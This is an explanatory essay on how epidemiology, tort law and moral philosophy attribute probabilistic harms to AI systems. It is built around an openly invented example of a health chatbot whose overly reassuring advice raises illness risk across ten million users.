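# Attributing Probabilistic Harms to AI Models

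## Risk raised across many people, and no way to say who was harmed

A probabilistic harm is an injury that an action makes more likely but not certain. When the action affects many people, more of them are injured than would have been otherwise. But many of the injured would have been injured anyway, and often nobody can tell which ones. Radiation and industrial chemicals can cause harm in this way. Epidemiologists have methods for estimating the size of such a harm across a population, and courts have rules for deciding whether one injured person may recover damages.

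AI systems are now a possible cause of such harm because so many people take advice from them. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose studying AI much as epidemiologists study air pollution, though AI can improve health as well as damage it. They cite a survey finding that one in six American adults uses a chatbot for health information at least once a month.

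Ordinary accidents are simpler. Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse swings into a worker and breaks her wrist. The wrist was sound a second earlier, the arm hit it hard enough to break bone, and nothing else in the room could have done so. The American Law Institute, a group of lawyers and judges that sets out American law in volumes called Restatements, makes the same point with a limb broken in a car crash. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, reprinted by Open Casebook, contrasts the crash with diseases that may take years to appear and whose known causes may explain only a fraction of the cases.

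Suppose a chatbot that gives health advice is slightly too reassuring about a certain early symptom. Some users who would have gone to a doctor wait instead, and a few of them develop a serious illness that earlier treatment would have prevented. People who have never used a chatbot also get this illness, and a doctor cannot tell the two kinds of case apart by examining the patient. Bad advice about a common symptom leaves no physical evidence that it contributed to an illness, unlike a few harmful substances that cause distinctive diseases. In *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (1984), a case about a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York gave the example of asbestosis, a lung disease that claimants tied to asbestos alone.

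### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, ten million people use a chatbot over one year. Without it, 20 in every 100,000 of them would have developed a particular illness that year. With it, 26 in every 100,000 do.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without the chatbot | 10,000,000 × 20/100,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases with the chatbot | 10,000,000 × 26/100,000 | 2,600 |
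| Excess cases | 2,600 − 2,000 | 600 |
| Risk difference | 26 − 20 per 100,000 | 6 per 100,000 |
| Relative risk (RR) | 26 ÷ 20 | 1.3 |
| Users per extra case | 1 ÷ 0.00006 | 16,667 |

The risk difference is the risk with the chatbot minus the risk without it, and the relative risk is the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) uses the relative risk to show how many times an exposure multiplies a risk, and the risk difference to count the cases it adds. In one of its examples, a treatment raises a risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. That relative risk of 3 sounds far worse than the invented chatbot's 1.3, but among ten million people the treatment would add 20 cases and the chatbot 600. The last row of the table shows what epidemiologists call the number needed to harm. On average, one extra person falls ill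 for every 16,667 who use the chatbot.

The excess of 600 is unlikely to be due to chance, by a test the E.D.N.Y. court applied to a very similar hypothetical. In that hypothetical, ten million people were exposed to a product, and 1,100 cancers were found where 1,000 were expected. The court used the square root of the expected number, about 32, as a rough guide to how much such a count varies by chance. It treated an excess of more than twice that as unlikely to be luck, so an excess of 100 meets the test. In the chatbot example, the square root of the expected 2,000 is about 45, and the excess is more than thirteen times that.

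This check accounts only for chance and assumes that the expected figure of 2,000 is correct. In practice, someone has to estimate that figure, and a company can't get it from its own usage logs, which cover only people who use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such logs to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. The invented example stipulates the baseline to isolate the difficulty that remains even when nobody disputes the totals.

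Hospital records list 2,600 people with the illness, but there is no way to tell from them which people became ill because of the chatbot's advice. The 600 extra cases are also a net figure. If the advice spared some users the illness, it must have caused it in more than 600 others.

### Exposure, comparator and the outcome nobody sees

Exposure here means contact with the AI system or its outputs as a possible cause of an outcome. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, where someone chooses to consult a chatbot, from ambient exposure, where AI reaches people who did not choose it, such as emergency department patients ranked by software. The invented example involves only personal exposure.

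Even then, the exposure varies, because the chatbot adapts its answers to each user and its maker updates the model during the year. Hernán and Robins describe the same problem with heart transplants. If a patient would survive with one surgeon and die with another, "the effect of a transplant" on him has no definite meaning until someone names the surgeon. A figure such as 6 per 100,000 therefore describes one mix of model versions and users in one year, and it may not hold for the next model.

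The comparator, or what would have happened instead, needs to be specified as carefully as the exposure, because an effect is always a difference between two courses of action. Hernán and Robins call "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until someone states the contrast, such as 150 mg a day for five years against no aspirin. For a chatbot, the alternative could be no AI at all, a web search, a human adviser or last year's model. The baseline of 20 per 100,000 in the example is the users' risk with no AI. If last year's model had already pushed the risk to 24, the new model adds 2 per 100,000, or 200 cases. If these users would instead have turned to unreliable websites and run a risk of 30, the chatbot prevents 400 cases. The same 2,600 people are ill whichever comparator is used, so a reported amount of harm is incomplete unless it names the comparator.

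The same comparison can be defined for a single person, but it can't be observed. Each user has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the chatbot and Y₀ without it, where 1 means ill and 0 means well. A user with Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0 fell ill because of the chatbot, while a user with Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 1 would have fallen ill anyway. Only Y₁ occurs for people who used the chatbot, so the records show a 1 for both users.

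Group figures get around this because of a small piece of algebra. The average of the individual effects equals the difference between the two average outcomes:

average of (Y₁ − Y₀) = average of Y₁ − average of Y₀ = 0.00026 − 0.00020 = 0.00006

An investigator can estimate the two averages on the right without seeing both outcomes in the same person. One average can come from people who used the chatbot and the other from people who did not, as long as the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the illness. The estimates show how many more people fell ill across the group, but not which people would have stayed well without the chatbot (Y₀ = 0).

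### The but-for test and the standard of proof

Lawyers also ask about potential outcomes. Under the but-for test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, applies this test to a defendant's "tortious conduct", meaning conduct that wrongs someone in a way the law recognises. Robertson (2009) frames the question as whether the conduct was necessary for the injury. In the notation above, the claimant must show that her Y₀ was 0.

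The test removes the defendant's wrongful conduct, which does not always mean removing the product. If the chatbot's maker was at fault for leaving out a warning to see a doctor, the court should compare what happened with what would have happened had the same chatbot included the warning, and the claimant must show that she would have heeded it. Similarly, when an employer failed to supply protective equipment, English courts ask whether the injured worker would have worn it. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English case about a late cancer diagnosis, Lord Nicholls, one of the five House of Lords judges, gave this as a standard example of a hypothetical that courts must settle.

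Courts apply the civil standard of proof. A claimant has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true, which lawyers often express as a probability above 50%. American courts call this the preponderance of the evidence, and English courts call it the balance of probabilities. Once a past event is proved to this standard, a court treats it as certain and, as Lord Nicholls noted, makes no discount for the chance that it did not happen. Courts generally treat what would have happened in the past the same way.

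All this is a formality for the broken wrist, but it may defeat the claims of the chatbot's users. The 600 excess cases make up about 23% of the 2,600, a share epidemiologists call the attributable fraction. If a court had only the group figures and treated this share as the chance that the chatbot caused any given case, it would turn away all 2,600 claimants while accepting that the chatbot had made hundreds of people ill.

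### Chance, missing facts and joint causes

An outcome may be undetermined because the process involves chance, because the facts are unknown, or because it has several joint causes. People confuse these cases, but they call for different responses.

In a chancy process, the same starting point can lead to different results. Hernán and Robins imagine a patient who has a 90% chance of dying if he has a transplant and a 10% chance if he does not. He has the transplant and dies. He would probably have lived without it, but if the process is chancy, nothing fixed that outcome in advance, and further research into his case could not settle whether he would have. Chatbots can add more chance, since many generate their words partly at random. The same user might be reassured on one occasion and told to see a doctor on another.

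If who falls ill is irreducibly a matter of chance, there may be no fact about which users the chatbot harmed. The chatbot raised each user's risk, including that of users who stayed well. Hogg, in *Re-establishing Orthodoxy in the Realm of Causation*, argues that no test of factual causation can deal adequately with this inherent uncertainty, and that the law must find other solutions.

When the facts are merely unknown, there is a definite answer to what would have happened to each user without the chatbot, but people lack the evidence to find it. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority in Gregg v Scott, took this to be the law's view of the world. The law firm CMS summarises his opinion as saying that everything has a determinate cause, even when nobody knows it, and that the law deals with ignorance through the burden of proof, so a claimant who cannot prove the connection loses. On this view,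 better evidence can help. Suppose one user's chat log shows her describing the symptom, reading that it was harmless and cancelling an appointment the same afternoon, while another user who fell ill had only asked about recipes. Both are among the 2,600, but the first has a far stronger case.

Lord Nicholls, dissenting in *Gregg v Scott*, was less comfortable assuming that there is a settled fact about what would have happened without the defendant's wrong. He reasoned that a past event either happened or did not, which justifies treating a 51% probability as the truth, but that a hypothetical event lacks this certainty.

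Population figures cannot show which of these two pictures is correct. A rate of 26 per 100,000 could result if 2,600 of ten million users were bound to fall ill and the rest were bound to stay well, or if all ten million ran the same small risk and about 2,600 were unlucky. Whether there are harmed individuals to find therefore depends partly on how the illness works in the body and how people make decisions, and a larger survey of the same sort would not settle it.

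Harm with several joint causes would be hard to attribute even if chance played no part and every fact were known. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a person whose old head injury has damaged her balance and who, years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The head injury, the ice, her shoes and the missing handrail may all have been necessary for the break. They call each of these a component cause, and the full set that makes the outcome inevitable a sufficient cause. A chatbot case could easily be similar. A user might get treatment too late because the chatbot reassured her, she dislikes doctors, and the clinic had a three-week wait. If any one of these had been absent, she would have been treated in time.

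The but-for test can still apply when a harm has several causes, because it doesn't require any of them to be the only cause. The American Law Institute states that wrongful conduct need only be one of the causes of an injury, whatever the others are. It adds a separate rule for cases in which two causes were each enough on their own, so that neither was necessary. Dividing the harm among its causes is harder. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 12 per 100,000 person-years among smokers who drink, 3 among drinkers who do not smoke, and 4 among smokers who do not drink. If these differences are causal, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases in people who do both, and alcohol for 8 of every 12. These add up to 17 because some cases need both causes and are counted twice. The 600 excess cases attributed to the chatbot may likewise be attributable to the clinics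 as well, and showing that the chatbot caused an illness does not by itself determine how much of the compensation its maker should pay.

A regulator or judge who has total figures but can't identify the people harmed faces three questions. How much harm did the AI system add, and compared with what? What can we say about a single person who used it and then fell ill? Who should answer for the added harm, and to whom, if nobody can ever identify the people who suffered it?

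## Whether being put at risk is itself a harm

In the invented example, 2,600 of the ten million users fell ill during the year. Many of those who stayed well still ran an extra risk. Some read the same reassuring answer as a user who fell ill, and waited just as long to see a doctor. If that risk was not itself a harm, all the chatbot's victims are among the 2,600. If it was, the chatbot harmed far more people, and they are much easier to find because the company's logs list everyone who used the product.

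Courts usually require an actual injury. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, cite several scholars who treat harm as essential to tort law, the law of wrongs for which one person can sue another. One of them, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein, writes in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that "there can be no damages if no one has been harmed", but she also argues that exposing someone to a risk can be a harm.

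Philosophers usually discuss this question using pure risks, which *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe, 2021) defines as risks that never lead to the injury and that the person at risk never knows about. A user who lies awake worrying after reading about the chatbot's flaw has suffered a harm, but the worry came from learning about the risk. Most writers in this debate also use Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, such as her interest in her health.

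### Finkelstein's argument from preferences

Finkelstein's argument, as her critics report it, has three steps:

1. Other things being equal, people prefer not to face a chance of harm.
2. Thwarting a person's preference makes her worse off.
3. Imposing an unwanted risk thwarts this preference, whether or not an injury follows.

She concludes that the risk lowers a person's welfare even if nothing else happens to her.

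Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that thwarting a person's preference need not make them worse off. Suppose a man wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes skiing, the snow does him no good. Likewise, people normally want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury, so a risk that leaves a user unhurt does not make them worse off. Bowen accepts that a few people may want to be free of risk for its own sake, and that risk might harm them, but this could not explain why it is wrong to endanger everyone else. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based view while calling it widely unpopular.

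Another of Bowen's objections applies to any view that counts risk as harm. In Bowen's example, two people suffer the same electric shock, a harm of 100 units, but one had faced a 50% chance of it and the other a 25% chance. If risk counts as harm in proportion to its probability, their totals are 150 and 125, although they suffered the same shock. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, which brings both totals back to 100. But then the shock leaves the person who faced the 50% chance 50 units worse off than if she had escaped it, and the other person 75 units worse off. Bowen finds it implausible that the harm a shock does should depend on how likely it was.

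Absorption also does little to prevent double counting in a large population, because nearly everyone at risk never suffers the harm. If each illness counts as 100 units of harm, the 600 excess cases in the chatbot example amount to 60,000 units. By Bowen's formula, an extra risk of 0.00006 counts as 0.006 units per user, which adds another 60,000 across ten million users. Absorbing the risk for the 2,600 who fell ill removes only about 16 units, so the total is still nearly twice the harm from the excess cases alone. A defender of Finkelstein could give risk a smaller weight, but would have to justify that weight.

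### Perry's reply: ignorance and derived interests

Stephen Perry argued against treating risk as harm in 1995. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* sets out his reasoning. Suppose the evidence pointed to a 25% chance of injury, but the true chance was zero. People had reason to fear injury, but the mistaken estimate did not harm anyone. If risk is itself a harm, Perry reasons, it must therefore be an objective feature of the world. He takes this feature to be a relative frequency, meaning the share of similar acts that end in injury.

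It is hard to decide which acts count as similar. The chatbot's extra risk is 6 per 100,000 among all its users, but it could be far higher among those who described the early symptom and zero among those who only asked for recipes. If earlier facts fix every outcome, we could in principle keep dividing the users until each group contains only people whom the chatbot will injure or only people whom it will not. The users who escaped injury would then belong to groups with no risk, and would have lost nothing. Any figure between zero and one depends on stopping before that point. Perry says that people generally stop at the narrowest group they can measure with current knowledge, but then whether a user was harmed would depend on the progress of medical research.

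This argument is much weaker if illness is partly a matter of chance, which the rates can't show. Some users would then have run a real risk no matter how finely they were divided into groups. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, raises another objection, which does not depend on determinism. He distinguishes core interests, such as life and health, from secondary interests, which matter because they protect the core ones. He considers a person's interest in not having others endanger her health secondary, so endangering it does not harm her unless it also sets back a core interest, for example by frightening her. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, replies that Perry assumes his conclusion by stipulating at the outset that the risk affects no core interest.

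### Rowe's objections to both readings of risk

Rowe argues that risk is not a harm, whether it is subjective (a matter of someone's beliefs) or objective. For subjective risk, he imagines Beth firing a six-shooter at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and never notices. Beth reasonably believes that one chamber holds a live bullet, so by her estimate Adam ran a one-in-six risk of death. But she had loaded a blank by mistake, so nothing could have hit him. Rowe argues that Beth's belief cannot set back Adam's interests.

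Rowe tests the objective reading with a case in which Beth sets up a machine that spins twenty lottery balls and shoots Adam if number 13 comes out. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine, and none once a ball comes out and settles the result, so the risk could begin to harm Adam only when she presses the start button. But suppose a perfect predictor could already tell that number 13 will not come out. Someone who looked after Adam's interests and knew of this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does Adam no harm.

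In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson answers with a different account of objective probability. He takes it to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts that anyone could know. Facts about the world fix this probability, as they fix the temperature, so it doesn't exist only in someone's mind. A risk in this sense can set back a person's interest in safety without her knowledge, as an undiscovered heart condition might. If a perfect predictor can rule out number 13, the ideal reasoner gives it a probability of zero. Adam then faces no risk, so his case can't show that real risks are harmless.

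This answers Rowe's objection, but it may not show that the chatbot's users who stayed well were harmed. If an ideal reasoner could have foreseen who would fall ill, those users faced no risk on Stefánsson's definition either, so on his account they were not harmed.

### Wronging someone without injuring them

An act wrongs a person if it violates her rights or treats her unjustifiably, even if it doesn't make her worse off. In one of Perry's examples, A promises B to do a pirouette at a certain time and fails to do it. B never relied on the promise and never finds out that A broke it. A has violated B's right but has not harmed him. Perry thinks people can similarly have a right not to be endangered by others, even though the danger is not itself a harm.

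John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, explains the wrong as a loss of autonomy, which he thinks requires a range of acceptable options. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from someone who never goes that way. He considers this loss a harm too, though not a material one. Placani objects that shooting at a comatose patient and missing is clearly a serious wrong, even though it doesn't change the patient's options. Bowen makes a similar point about babies. The theory also doesn't fit bad advice well. A trap changes what is safe to do, while the chatbot described waiting as safer than it was, and the user could still have gone to a doctor.

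Placani's account appeals to dignity. She argues that someone who tries to injure another person treats the victim as a target and denies her equal moral status. On this view, that sets back a core interest, so the risk harms the victim as well as wronging her, even if she never learns of it. Rowe replies that if Beth tries to shoot Adam, she insults him just as much when her gun holds a blank, so the insult does not depend on any objective risk. Bowen thinks Placani reverses the order of explanation, since endangering people is disrespectful only because there is already a duty not to do it. Placani restricts her argument to people who intend harm and act without the victim's consent. She allows that careless risks may also offend dignity, but does not say which ones. Her argument therefore does not cover a chatbot maker that failed to notice a flaw.

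In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) give a general reason to doubt explanations based on either harm or autonomy. If an act is wrong, risking that act is sometimes wrong too, whatever makes the act wrong. The explanation of why the risk is wrong should therefore be closely related to the explanation of why the act is wrong. Bowen instead proposes that people have a right that others not make it too easy for them to be harmed. If someone plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate and the chamber is empty, the housemate is unhurt, but Bowen thinks the housemate's rights are violated because she could easily have died.

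### McCarthy's right against risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. McCarthy holds that rights are not absolute, so this one need not forbid driving. For example, someone who suddenly needs a little of an absent person's medicine to save his own life may take it, though he owes compensation afterwards. Roughly, infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk as the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of a 10-unit harm is as heavy a burden as a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm.

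Handfield and Pisciotta defend the risk-liability theory, which combines this right with a duty to pay compensation for infringing it. The theory allows several payment rules. To compare them in the chatbot example, suppose that the illness costs each sufferer $100,000, that the maker wrongly imposed all the extra risk, and that the chatbot caused exactly the 600 excess cases.

| Rule | Who receives money | Each receives | Total |
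|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | All ten million users | $6 | $60 million |
| Natural lottery | The 600 users the chatbot made ill | $100,000 | $60 million |
| Risk proportionality | All 2,600 users who fell ill | About $23,077 | $60 million |

The maker pays the same total under each rule. The natural lottery rule is the most like ordinary negligence law. McCarthy reasons that this rule also compensates users who stay well, because each of them was guaranteed full payment if the risk led to harm. But the guarantee is worth little to the chatbot's users, since none of them could prove that the chatbot made them ill.

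Direct payment avoids this problem, and Handfield and Pisciotta think it may also suit some injuries that money cannot repair. In a case they take from McCarthy, scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. A modest sum might compensate her for the small risk now, but no sum could if she were later about to die of the cancer. However, direct payment requires working out how much risk each defendant imposed, which is often very difficult.

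The theory also survives Perry's argument from determinism, because it treats imposing a risk as a wrong and not as a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta argue that whether an act was wrong depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen at the time. A man who plays Russian roulette on someone else can't defend himself by showing later that the chamber was always going to be empty. Similarly, a chatbot maker could have wronged a user whose body would have fought off the illness whatever she did.

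A court could reach a similar result by dropping the harm requirement, the idea in Adar and Perry's title. Users who stayed well could then sue a careless maker without proving that the risk harmed them. The court would still have to decide how much to award people who had lost nothing. McCarthy's expected cost is one possible measure.

### Three test cases

A user might have taken the bad advice, stayed well and never learned of the flaw. On Finkelstein's view, the risk harmed her, because a person's preference can be thwarted without her knowing. Perry and Rowe would say it did not, though Perry allows that it may have violated her rights. On McCarthy's theory, the maker infringed her right and owes her compensation. The natural lottery rule would already have provided that compensation if its guarantee were reliable. Bowen would ask how easily she could have fallen ill.

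Now suppose she knew the chatbot sometimes missed serious symptoms and used it anyway because it was free and immediate. Finkelstein's argument no longer applies, because it covers only unwanted risks. Placani excludes the case too, since free and informed consent can remove the wrong. If the advice then makes her ill, she has suffered a harm, but perhaps nobody has wronged her. But a user who thought the chatbot was as reliable as a doctor has not accepted the extra risk merely by clicking through the terms of service.

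McCarthy imagines a weekly pleasure drive that has one chance in a million of killing Jones, who lives beside the route. The pleasure is enough to justify the drive. Many people would still object to playing Russian roulette on Jones for the same pleasure, with one bullet in a million chambers. McCarthy suggests the difference may lie in the person's intentions. The chatbot's extra risk of illness is 60 in a million, and by his reasoning it could be permissible if the advice did its users enough good. Oberdiek's theory has trouble with risks this small because they seldom make an option unacceptable. Placani considers only non-trivial increases in risk.

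Public health programmes that screen people without symptoms raise the same issue, because some of those people receive treatment they did not need. *“First, do no harm”?*, a paper on the ethics of screening, considers whether such programmes could be impermissible even when they are effective overall. It defends looking at how a policy changes each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. For the chatbot, that would mean asking whether each group of users could expect to gain from it, since users could benefit on average even if one group mostly bore the risk.

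### What an evaluator would count

On Perry and Rowe's view, an evaluator measuring harm should count injuries. In the example, that means estimating how many illnesses the chatbot caused, starting from the 600 excess cases. Users who were put at risk but did not fall ill are not counted, although an evaluator might record separately that the maker wronged them.

Under McCarthy's theory, an evaluator would count expected injuries, weighted by severity. This also gives 600 if the risk estimate is right, but the two counts can differ by chance. If a flaw expected to cause 600 illnesses happened to cause only 500, the injury count would be 500 and the expected count would still be 600. An evaluator can also estimate expected injuries before a model is released, when there are no injuries to count.

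On Finkelstein's view, an evaluator would count unwanted exposures to risk as harms, in addition to the injuries. On Oberdiek's, the evaluator would count people who lost a safe option, and on Placani's, people whom someone had tried to harm. Neither of these last two numbers can be calculated from illness rates. Counting exposures without weighting them by risk would be misleading, since ten million harmless questions about recipes would outweigh a thousand answers recommending a dangerous dose of a drug.

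Adler argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) that regulators have no moral basis for using risk in the sense of relative frequency. This is a serious objection to treating a figure such as 6 per 100,000 as a harm to each user, but a weaker objection to using it to estimate how many illnesses to expect. Expected injuries are the most practical unit for comparing models before release, because an evaluator can estimate them without deciding whether chance is real or whether people who escape injury were harmed.

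## Excess cases, caused cases and the probability that one case was caused

An evaluator who counts injuries starts from the 600 excess cases, which give an attributable fraction of 23% (600 of 2,600). The probability of causation is the chance that the exposure caused a particular person's illness. If a court picked one of the 2,600 ill users at random, that chance could be anywhere from 23% to 100%, even if every number in the example is exact. Lawyers and expert witnesses have nonetheless treated the attributable fraction as the probability of causation.

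### Deriving the attributable fraction

Let N be the number of users, R₁ their risk with the chatbot and R₀ their risk without it. The users have N × R₁ cases, and N × R₀ of these were to be expected anyway. The excess is the difference. Dividing it by all the users' cases removes N:

attributable fraction among the exposed = (R₁ − R₀)/R₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR

With an RR of 1.3, this is 0.3/1.3, or 23%, which matches 600 out of 2,600. An RR of 2 gives 50%, and an RR of 10 gives 90%.

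A health ministry may care more about the chatbot's share of all cases in the country, including those among people who never used it. Suppose the country has 50 million people, and a share p of them, here one fifth, are users. If non-users run the baseline risk R₀, then:

overall risk = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀ = R₀ × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

excess risk = p(R₁ − R₀) = R₀ × p(RR − 1)

population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1))

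For the chatbot this is 0.06/1.06, or 5.7%. Counting cases gives the same answer. The 40 million non-users have 8,000 cases and the users have 2,600, which makes 10,600 in total, and 600 of those are excess cases.

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* traces this measure to a 1953 paper by Levin. *The population-attributable fraction for time-dependent exposures and competing risks* (2019) gives an equivalent formula, which multiplies the fraction among the exposed by the share of all cases that occur in exposed people. The population fraction depends on both how many people use the chatbot and how dangerous it is. If two fifths of the country used it, the fraction would rise to 10.7%, even though no user's risk had changed. Estimating p may be difficult, since Parikh and colleagues find that epidemiology has no framework for measuring exposure to AI.

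Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that the population fraction can be read as the share of disease that would disappear without the exposure, as it often is, only if someone can name an intervention that would lower the exposed people's risk to the baseline and change nothing else. Withdrawing the chatbot would not meet this condition if its users turned to worse websites. Levine also warns that a broad definition of exposure can produce a large fraction without explaining anything. For example, counting everyone over 15 as exposed would attribute practically all breast cancer to being over 15.

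Levine also criticises a common misreading of the attributable fraction. Some reports put this fraction at about 25% for the main breast cancer risk factors, and people have taken that to mean that known causes play no part in the other 75% of cases. It would be the same mistake to conclude that the chatbot had nothing to do with 77% of its users' cases.

### Cases that would have happened later

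Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, explain why this is a mistake. They follow a group of exposed people for a fixed period and divide those who fall ill into three types:

- Type 0, or unaffected cases: the exposure made no difference to when the person fell ill.
- Type 1, or hastened cases: the person would have fallen ill before the end of the period anyway, but later.
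- Type 2, or added cases: the person would not have fallen ill by the end of the period.

The exposure helped to cause both the hastened cases and the added ones. But a hastened case is counted among both the observed and the expected cases, so it cancels out of the excess. If the exposure never prevents the illness, the excess equals the number of added cases. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) describes a caused case as one in which the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did, and an added case as one in which the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur at all during the study.

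Greenland and Robins show how large the gap can be with an example about soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six of these in the last five years and none in the first five. Without the radiation, 18 would have developed it. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25%. Two biological explanations fit these figures:

- The radiation aged everyone by five years with respect to leukaemia, so each soldier who was going to get the disease got it five years early. The last six cases would have fallen outside the 20 years, and the other 18 would have occurred later within it. The radiation contributed to all 24 cases, and the caused fraction is 100%.
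- The radiation produced cancerous mutations in six soldiers and did nothing to the rest. The other 18 cases arose independently, and the caused fraction is 25%.

A perfect comparison group would confirm that 18 cases were expected without the radiation, but it could not show how many of those 18 occurred earlier because of the radiation. Greenland and Robins point out that a larger study would not help either. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could answer the question.

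The gap tends to widen as the study gets longer. In their most extreme example, the exposed people are Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies, which at the time killed everyone who developed symptoms. Rabies caused all of these deaths. But by 120 years after infection, every victim would have died even without rabies, so the excess fraction is zero.

### When an AI makes an illness come sooner

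The chatbot could easily hasten illnesses, since its bad advice does harm by delaying treatment. Suppose it shortens the time to illness by the same proportion for everyone who is going to fall ill, so that an illness due after 13 months starts after 10. Without the chatbot, these illnesses would have started at a steady rate of 2,000 a year. With it, every illness due in the first 15.6 months starts within 12 months, and 15.6 months at the old rate gives 2,600 cases. The excess is still 600 and the RR is still 1.3, but the chatbot contributed to every case.

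A less extreme possibility is that the chatbot added 600 cases, hastened 1,000 and had no effect on the other 1,000. The probability of causation for a randomly chosen case would then be 1,600/2,600, or 62%.

The number of hastened cases depends partly on how often people have more than one route to the same illness. Gatto and Campbell calculate this for a disease with two routes. One requires the exposure and one other factor, and the other requires two different factors. If each of the three factors is present in 40% of people and they are independent, 6.4% of exposed people have both routes. If the routes share a factor, an exposed person needs only two factors to have both, and the figure is 16%. Bad advice may well share factors with other causes of delay. For example, a user who dislikes doctors is more likely both to welcome a reassuring answer and to miss treatment later in the year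 for some other reason.

Höfler (2005) reports in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that courts count an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later or not at all. This definition includes hastened cases, so a user who fell ill in March instead of November has a claim even though she adds nothing to the year's total.

But the share of caused cases does not measure how much time the victims lost. Greenland and Robins imagine a machine-gun bullet killing a soldier ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death whether he would otherwise have died in the explosion or survived it and lived another 70 years. If the chatbot shortens the time to illness as described above, 2,600 people each lose less than two months of health on average. If it instead adds 600 cases and hastens none, only those 600 people are harmed, but each may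 lose decades of health.

Greenland and Robins therefore recommend measuring the time lost wherever timing matters. With a good comparison group, investigators can estimate the average time lost among exposed people without knowing how many cases the exposure hastened. Without strong biological assumptions, they cannot estimate the average for people who fell ill at a particular time, so they cannot use the method to determine what one claimant lost. Timing is irrelevant to some questions, such as whether a drug given during labour causes deaths before the end of delivery. The excess fraction is the right measure there, because a death that comes a few minutes early is not an additional death.

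When a study reports rates, meaning cases per person per year, the fraction calculated from them can differ from both the caused fraction and the excess fraction. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves everyone's lifetime. It contributes to every death, so the caused fraction is 100%. It also doubles the death rate, so the fraction calculated from rates is 50%. If deaths are counted up to the average lifetime without the exposure, the excess fraction is 27%. For an illness as rare as the one in the chatbot example, rates and risks give nearly the same fraction over a year, but neither measures how many cases the chatbot hastened.

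### Cases the chatbot prevented

The excess of 600 is also net of any cases the chatbot prevented, since the same chatbot that wrongly reassures some users may persuade others to see a doctor in time. To keep this problem separate from the one about timing, count a case as caused only if the user would otherwise have stayed well all year. The totals in the example could then have come about in any of these ways, among others:

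| Cases caused | Cases prevented | Cases with the chatbot | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 2,000 + 600 − 0 = 2,600 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 + 1,000 − 400 = 2,600 | 38% |
| 1,500 | 900 | 2,000 + 1,500 − 900 = 2,600 | 58% |
| 2,600 | 2,000 | 2,000 + 2,600 − 2,000 = 2,600 | 100% |

The RR is 1.3 in every row. In the last row, the chatbot prevented all 2,000 cases that would otherwise have occurred and caused 2,600 cases in other people. This is far-fetched but consistent with the totals.

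Suppose a chatbot maker defends its product by proving that the chatbot prevented 900 illnesses. If nobody disputes the totals, the chatbot must have caused 1,500, and the probability that it caused a given claimant's illness rises from 23% to 58%. Evidence that would help the maker with a regulator weighing benefits against harms would therefore weaken its defense against individual claimants.

Epidemiologists often assume that an exposure never protects anyone, which they call "no prevention" or monotonicity. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes this assumption as reasonable in a wide range of studies. It may be reasonable for a poison, but it is much less plausible for a chatbot that gives some good medical advice. The assumption fails if investigators can find any group whose risk the chatbot lowers, such as people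 who would never have thought to see a doctor without it. Failing to find such a group would not prove the assumption, because the people the chatbot helped might be scattered among those it harmed.

### The probability of necessity and its bounds

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the quantity in the last column a formal definition in 1999. He called it the probability of necessity, and *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes that other writers call it the probability of causation. In the notation of potential outcomes:

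probability of necessity = P(Y₀ = 0, given that the person was exposed and Y₁ = 1)

In the example, this is the share of ill users who would have stayed well without the chatbot. If Y records only whether someone fell ill during the year, the definition leaves out hastened cases, since those users would have fallen ill that year anyway (Y₀ = 1).

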